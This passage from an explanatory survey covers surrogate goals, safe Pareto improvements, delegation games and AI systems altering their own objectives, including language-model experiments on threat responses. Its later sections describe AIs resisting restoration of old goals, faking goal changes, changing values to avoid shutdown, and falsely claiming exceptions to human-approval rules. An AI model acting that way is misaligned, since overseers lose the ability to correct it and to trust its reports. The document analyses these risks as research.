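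Targets can become tougher even if nobody plans it. If those with tougher representatives do better, others may copy them or go out of business. Kovařík expects surrogate goals to work in some settings but doubts that getting the details right would be enough to make most threats harmless. A target that met the condition of foreknowledge independence would not become tougher, but others may find it hard to tell whether a target meets that condition.

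The problem may be easier to avoid if the target adopts the surrogate goal first and leaves all later bargaining decisions to the representative. The representative is then as averse to the sphere as to the real damage, so it values the two policies at −46 and −64 whichever kind of threat it faces, and has no reason to become tougher. If the target instead decides how tough to be before handing over to the representative, it does so knowing that surrogate threats can't hurt it.

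For this reason, the Center on Long-Term Risk suspects that surrogate goals may work only if targets adopt them before making other bargaining commitments. Adopting them first would be simpler for a party to an isolated dispute than for a company that spends years designing its representative. Baumann adds that a target that already has a surrogate goal can more safely make commitments hostile to threateners, because any punishment will be aimed at the surrogate.

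Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. The Center's example is a strict rule that an AI may not change its values without human approval. If a war left nobody alive to approve the change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out another difficulty when considering a similar idea. Once an AI that can change its own goals hates platinum spheres, it has a reason to protect itself with a second surrogate goal, or to delete the first. Baumann replies that the AI could also value keeping its goals as they are, but admits that it isn't clear how to arrange this without blocking useful changes. An agent that chose the best overall policy for its original goals and always followed it could take threats about spheres seriously without coming to hate them.

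### Tests with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could respond to surrogate threats as they would to ordinary ones. They used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios, which people checked and corrected. In one, a restaurant owner has refused to buy a listing in a fraudulent business directory. Depending on the version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about his restaurant or to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending money on baking pineapple pizzas.

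The researchers sampled 20 responses to each threat to estimate how often a model gave in. Some models were inclined never to give in to anything, which would have made the test trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. The researchers therefore first wrote instructions that led the models to give in to some serious threats and ignore pointless ones. They then tried several ways of adding the surrogate goal:

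- *Prompting:* they explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to treat the burning of money as equally harmful.
- *Fine-tuning:* they trained GPT-3.5 on surrogate threats, paired in most versions with responses to the corresponding ordinary threats. They used 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing.
- *Three steps:* they asked a model whether a text contained a surrogate threat. If it did, they had the model rewrite it as an ordinary threat and then respond to the new text in a fresh conversation. In another version, they also trained GPT-3.5 to do the rewriting.

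With the three-step method, the model doesn't see the original threat when it decides, so it can't refuse on the grounds that the threat was harmless. Its values also don't change, so the method is close to the rule for achieving concession equivalence without a new goal.

To look for side effects, the researchers also used 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The last column gives the approximate change in how often models acted to save the money:

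| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Change when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |
| Prompting, with written reasoning | Much worse | Slightly over 5 points |
| Prompting, without written reasoning | Much worse | Over 10 points |

Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method because it combines a good match with few side effects. It worked less well with GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios were usable. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on standard tests of ability. Simple prompting made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on these tests, apparently because it refused to answer more often, but did not affect the similarly capable GPT-4. These models date from 2023 and 2024,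 and current ones may follow the simple prompt more accurately.

The experiments tested only the target's side, so no threatener had to decide whether to trust the surrogate goal. The models' only options were to give in or refuse. A real business might respond to attack advertisements by running positive ones, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent response to burning money is. For cases like this, Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract from the target with each kind of threat.

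## What can go wrong when the stated and the true objective differ?

A surrogate goal is a mismatch that the principal wants. Most mismatches are accidents, and to judge either kind we need a way to measure how large one is and what it costs. Sourbut and colleagues provide this with delegation games, in which each principal leaves every decision to one representative and the representatives then play each other. In their example of two self-driving cars, the cars' scores differ from their passengers' payoffs:

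| Car 1, car 2 | Cars' scores | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway, motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Motorway, beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beachfront, motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beachfront, beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Both cars take the motorway, so the passengers get 2 and 3. They would get 4 and 6 if car 1 took the beachfront road.

Such losses can have four causes, and Sourbut and colleagues measure each on a scale from 0 to 1. The first is individual alignment, or how closely a representative's preferences match its principal's. To calculate it for car 1, we rescale both sets of payoffs to run from −1 to 1, which leaves the preferences unchanged:

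| Car 1, car 2 | Car 1's score | Passenger 1's payoff | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, motorway | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Motorway, beachfront | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Beachfront, motorway | −1/3 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Beachfront, beachfront | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Individual alignment is 1 minus half the largest gap, so identical preferences score 1 and opposite ones score 0. Car 1 scores 1/3, and car 2, whose largest gap is 1/3, scores 5/6. Using the largest gap keeps the arithmetic simple, but it also gives a score of 0 to some objectives that aren't exact opposites. The researchers' experiments avoid this by combining the gaps at all outcomes.

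Collective alignment compares each representative with an imaginary one that cares about all the representatives' scores. The cars get 1/3 on this measure. Individual capability measures how far a representative gets from its worst possible reply towards its best. Collective capability measures how far the representatives get from their worst equilibrium towards their highest possible average. The cars average 3 in equilibrium and 4 if they take different roads, so a pair that always averaged at least 3.5 would have a collective capability of 0.5.

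Better cooperation between the cars might not help the passengers much, because the cars average 4 no matter which one takes the beachfront road, while the passengers average 5 if car 1 takes it and 3 if car 2 does.

### How much can a mismatch cost?

Sourbut and colleagues proved an upper limit on how far the principals' average payoff can fall below the best available. For two cars on the motorway, we can calculate it like this:

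1. The passengers would do best if car 1 took the beachfront road. That would lower car 1's score by 1 and raise car 2's by 3.
2. Convert these changes into the passengers' units. Car 1's scores cover three times the range of its passenger's payoffs, so its loss becomes 1/3. Car 2 and its passenger have equal ranges. The average gain is (3 − 1/3)/2, or 1.33.
3. Allow for misalignment. The converted scores can be wrong at both outcomes, by up to 4/3 each time for passenger 1 and up to 1 for passenger 2. This adds 2.33 on average.

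The passengers therefore lose at most 3.67 on average. They actually lose 2.5, since they average 2.5 and could average 5.

The main theorem divides the representatives' part of this limit into individual mistakes, failures to cooperate, and a remainder. The remainder arises when the representatives' scores exaggerate one principal's stakes relative to another's. Even perfectly aligned and cooperative representatives may then choose an outcome that is Pareto-optimal for the principals but doesn't give them the highest total.

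Representatives can each be aligned with their own principal and still reach a bad outcome, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This can happen even when the representatives have nearly the same interests. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two players each name a sum and both receive the lower one, except that whoever named it gets a small bonus and the other pays a small penalty. When there are many possible sums, the players' interests almost coincide. But each wants to name slightly less than the other, so both name the lowest allowed sum in the only equilibrium.

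Sourbut and colleagues also ran experiments on random games with about ten outcomes each. They varied one measure at a time, kept the others at 0.9, and generated 25 games at each step. The principals' average payoff rose as each measure increased. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attributed to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. The pattern also held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, although the theoretical limits became looser.

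In another test, they tried to estimate the measures from samples of play in 100 random games of various sizes. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability, because capability depends on what the representatives could have achieved, which an observer may never see.

A mismatch may cause no losses at all, even though there is a limit on how large they can be. In the Temptation Game, the bonus for refraining lowers the alignment of Player 1's robot from 1 to 0.8 by the same measure, but raises Player 1's payoff from 1 to 4. An alignment score doesn't show whether a mismatch influences other players usefully or only leads to bad choices.

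### Delegating one decision or all of them

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when a principal should delegate despite being unsure what the representative believes and wants. Their model has no opponents, so a mismatch between principal and representative can't help the principal by changing anyone else's behaviour.

It has been proved that a principal should hand over every decision in a sufficiently wide range only if the representative shares every preference she would have between options once she knew its beliefs and values. If they disagreed about any two options, the disagreement would lead to a loss in at least one decision in the range.

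A narrower range requires less agreement. Suppose someone will offer Alice a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. She thinks rain is 50 percent likely. Her representative, Bob, will put the chance at either 60 or 40 percent, but Alice thinks he is very underconfident and that it always rains when he says 60 and never when he says 40.

If the ticket costs 50 cents, Bob buys it only when it is going to rain, which earns Alice 25 cents on average. If it costs 90 cents, he never buys it, although Alice would want it if she heard him say 60 percent. But she wouldn't have bought it on her own, so leaving the decision to Bob costs her nothing. At every price, she does at least as well by delegating as by deciding alone, even though she and Bob would sometimes disagree.

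A representative may also have opportunities that the principal lacks. In another example, Alice is equally likely to come across any of three boxes, which are worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average if she opens them. She opens a box only if its average isn't negative, so she earns an average of 0.67 per box she comes across. Bob follows the same rule but is equally likely to come across any of five boxes, Alice's three and two others worth 2.5 and 5, so he would earn her 1.90 per box. Alice could pay Bob up to 1.23 per box and still gain.

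Now suppose Bob dislikes the work and opens only boxes worth more than 2.2. He skips the box worth 2, which lowers Alice's average by 0.40 to 1.50. That is still more than twice what she earns alone, so she accepts the loss in exchange for access to better boxes.

### Doing better by misreading the game

A representative can also misunderstand the game. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses, so it makes sense to prepare for the worst. A maximin strategy does this by maximizing the player's lowest possible average payoff. In *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) ask whether players who use this rule in other games must do badly. An influential evolutionary argument, associated with Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman, implies that such players should eventually die out.

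In one of their games, both players choose among x, y and z. This table gives the row player's payoffs, and the column player's follow the same pattern:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| **y** | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| **z** | 8 | 4 | 3 |

In the only equilibrium, each player chooses x half the time and y and z a quarter of the time each, and averages 5.75. The maximin strategy is to choose y five eighths of the time and z otherwise, which guarantees an average of at least 5.5. But if both players use it, each averages 6.125. Since neither plays x, they both choose y 39 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent in equilibrium, and each gets 8 when they do.

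However, this doesn't show that a principal should want a representative who uses maximin:

| Own strategy | Against the equilibrium strategy | Against maximin |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 5.75 | 5.625 |
| Maximin | 5.75 | 6.125 |
| Always y | 5.75 | 7.625 |

If the other side uses maximin, a principal does best by telling its representative to play y. Two cautious players do well together only if neither side exploits the other's caution.

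A player who uses maximin keeps the same objective but pursues it differently. If the players' objective were instead to maximise their lead over each other, like managers paid for relative profit, each would average 5.95, which is also better than they do in equilibrium.

Playing cautiously can also help when players fail to coordinate. In another of the paper's games, players who choose at random between the strategies of two equilibria average a payoff of 1.75 each, while maximin guarantees each player 2.

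Hargreaves Heap and Seven proved that if both players have at least two actions and one has at least three, there are games where mutual maximin beats every equilibrium for both players, even after small changes to the payoffs. The same is true of games where an equilibrium beats mutual maximin. They also proved that the two classes of games have the same cardinality, but cardinality is a poor measure of how common each class is, since a short line contains as many points as a long one.

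### Using the objective in the wrong situation

A principal usually alters an objective with a particular game in mind, but the representative may apply it in others. Suppose Player 1's robot also has access to a resource that nobody controls. Refraining there influences no one and gives Player 1 a payoff of 4 instead of 5. The altered objective earns Player 1 an extra 3 units each time the robot plays the Temptation Game and loses 1 each time it encounters the other resource. If the robot encounters that resource more than three times as often as it plays the Temptation Game, Player 1 would have done better to keep the original objective.

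*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) discusses advanced AI systems that change their own goals to influence others. Such a system might adopt a strong aversion to giving in to blackmail. As with dormant surrogate goals, it would then have to distinguish threats from ordinary trade, such as a barista refusing to hand over a latte without $3.95. The system might also need to pay some of its enemies to become allies.

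Honesty can cause similar trouble. An agent that can't lie can make believable promises, but suppose it must defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the surrounding fields if it can't tell which it is facing. Say the defender loses 2 from a raid and 10 if the castle is destroyed.

If the defender can lie, the attacker ignores whatever it says and raids the fields, and the defender loses 2. If the defender can't lie, it will announce when the castle is strong, so the attacker can infer from silence that the castle is weak. The attacker then destroys the castle half the time, and the defender loses 10 each time, or 5 on average.

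One safeguard is to limit the altered objective to the situation it was meant for. Herrmann and colleagues' result supports this, since a narrower range of decisions requires less agreement. But the representative must be able to recognise that situation, and every exception gives the opponent something else to check. The opponent may also look for a way to make the same demand outside the limits.

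### Misjudging the game

An altered objective can also fail in the situation it was designed for. Miller and colleagues describe two negotiators who must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one of them can't bear to accept less than $80, the other will probably give in. If both feel this way, neither gets anything.

A principal who misjudges the other side can lose money by sending a stubborn representative. Suppose two negotiators are splitting $100. Two flexible negotiators get $50 each, a flexible one accepts $20 from a stubborn one, and two stubborn ones get nothing. A stubborn representative then earns more on average than a flexible one if the other side is more than 40 percent likely to be flexible. A principal who thinks the chance is 60 percent will choose a stubborn one. If the chance is really 20 percent, the principal will average $16 instead of the $26 that a flexible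 representative would have earned.

Giving the instruction an expiry date limits how long such a mistake can last, but also how much it can achieve. A rival deciding whether to build a factory that will run for 20 years has little reason to care about a manager's one-year contract.

Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) reduce the need for predictions, but the principals could still be wrong about the payoffs or about whether their representatives treat the old and new games alike.

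### Changing the objective back

In the Temptation Game, Player 1 would gain by restoring the robot's old preferences once Player 2 has left access free. But under the robot's altered objective, grabbing is worth 5 and refraining is worth 6, so a robot that could anticipate and prevent the restoration would have a reason to do so.

Although dangerous, this resistance is useful because it helps convince Player 2 that the robot will refrain. A reset switch would remove the danger, but if Player 2 knew about it, they would go back to controlling access.

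Miller and colleagues consider an AI that changes its goals but leaves behind a hidden computer virus that later restores the old ones. The changed AI wouldn't want this, so it would spend resources searching for the virus. Other agents would also suspect that such a virus existed, so the AI's change of goals would do less to win their trust.

An objective is easier to change back if it comes from a payment contract. A manager whose pay depends on revenue has no reason to pursue revenue once the contract ends. But as noted earlier, the representative may care about other things more than pay, and the two parties could secretly rewrite the contract.

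Checkable promises, such as token games, don't change anyone's objectives, so there is nothing to change back. But someone has to enforce the promises, and they can't improve every game.

### What successors inherit

Objectives can drift if each new version of a representative decides what the next one will want. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that wants only paperclips and another that wants only thumbtacks. To trust each other, both adopt a compromise goal that gives the two products equal weight. They then meet a third, more powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose the results would be:

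| | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Value by the first AI's original goal | Value by the compromise goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse and fight | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Adopt the new goal | 0 | 30 | 0 | 15 |

The AI originally wanted only paperclips, but it accepts the deal because the deal serves its current goal. It agreed to every change to its goal, and it ends up hating paperclips.

To prevent this, the AI could refuse any change that is worse according to even one of its earlier goals, but in this example that would lead to war. If the AI instead makes its current goals easy to replace, its partners have less reason to trust those goals.

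Competition could also erode the original goals. Suppose AIs gain resources by caring more about being good partners, and those that fall slightly behind die. Miller and colleagues argue that if the AIs can't agree on a limit on this, they will give up almost everything else they care about. Even with an agreed limit, one AI might cheat in a way that only the neighbour it wanted to impress could see.

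The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that early AI systems, or the people overseeing them, will make commitments that prevent their successors from using SPIs. It hopes to produce a checklist of warning signs for people and AIs to consult before they commit. It acknowledges that a checklist may not help much in a race to commit first, and that efforts to prevent bad commitments could delay useful ones.

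### Who else pays?

A Pareto improvement for the principals may hurt people outside the game, such as customers who pay more when managers' contracts soften price competition. The principals may not gain enough to compensate those people. When spiteful contracts helped two quantity-setting firms reach the cartel outcome, the firms gained a total of 0.007 and their customers lost 0.024.

Counting outsiders as players and requiring that none of them lose would give each of them a veto. In the Demand Game, people living in the desert would benefit if a harmless clash replaced war. A foreign arms manufacturer would lose sales, however, and counting its losses would disqualify the new instructions. The definition of an SPI doesn't specify whose losses matter, so someone has to decide.

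### Open changes and false reports

A principal can openly change its representative's objective, or it can give the representative false information. Suppose a firm's true cost is 1/2 per unit, but it enters 3/8 into its program to make the program compete harder. If the program also handles one-off orders, it may accept one at 0.45 per unit and lose 0.05 on each unit. The firm could instead openly tell the program to act as if the cost were 3/8 against this rival only and to use the true cost elsewhere, which a single false entry can't do.

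False reports can correct only some of a representative's mistakes. In 60,000 random games, Dube measured how much representatives lost by playing imperfectly and how much of that loss a different report could recover. The average loss was 1.64, of which a different report could recover 1.17. In 58 percent of cases, no report could recover the whole loss.

A principal can also deceive the other side by pretending to have changed its representative's objective. In the Temptation Game, Player 1 gets 4 from a real change, 5 from a fake one that Player 2 believes, and 1 from a fake one that Player 2 sees through. Faking gives Player 1 a higher expected payoff than a real change if Player 2 is less than 25 percent likely to notice. Miller and colleagues therefore expect other agents to look for evidence that is hard to fake, and many AIs to choose goals that others can easily verify.

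The ability to change its goals can make an agent less trustworthy. Someone who breaks a promise normally loses their reputation, but an AI might win back trust by visibly altering itself, so it has less to lose by breaking a promise. Others may also be suspicious of agents that could easily make themselves honest but don't.

### Should AI systems be allowed to change their values?

Developers might want to forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval, because what they have learned about those values may no longer hold after a change. The AI could also drift from its original goals, pretend to change them, or change them to avoid being switched off, as one does in a story by Miller and colleagues.

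Miller and colleagues argue that a rational AI would usually protect its goals even without a ban on changing them, because it would judge any replacement by the goals it already had. They think most exceptions would meet three conditions: the AI expects the change to serve its old goals, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe its goals. Surrogate goals meet these conditions, so a ban would apply to some of the changes most likely to be useful.

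The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests allowing an AI to change its values without human approval if the change is a surrogate goal and the AI can't consult any humans, such as when none are left. The Center believes this would add very little risk of misalignment.

But the AI would have to decide for itself whether both conditions held. An AI with harmful goals could falsely claim that they did, and even a well-meaning one might find it hard to tell a surrogate goal from a more dangerous change. The benefit of the exception is also uncertain, because the Center expects advanced AIs to use SPIs by default, though not with overwhelming confidence.

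Developers could avoid part of this dispute by approving a surrogate goal in advance, while they can still examine it. The Center also suspects that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making other bargaining commitments, which is another reason for early approval. However, developers would have to anticipate which threats the AI might face.

An AI could also keep its values and commit to treating surrogate threats like ordinary ones, or use a renegotiation program. A ban only on changing values would allow both methods, but a ban on all irreversible commitments would not. With either method, the other side would still have to verify how the AI would respond.
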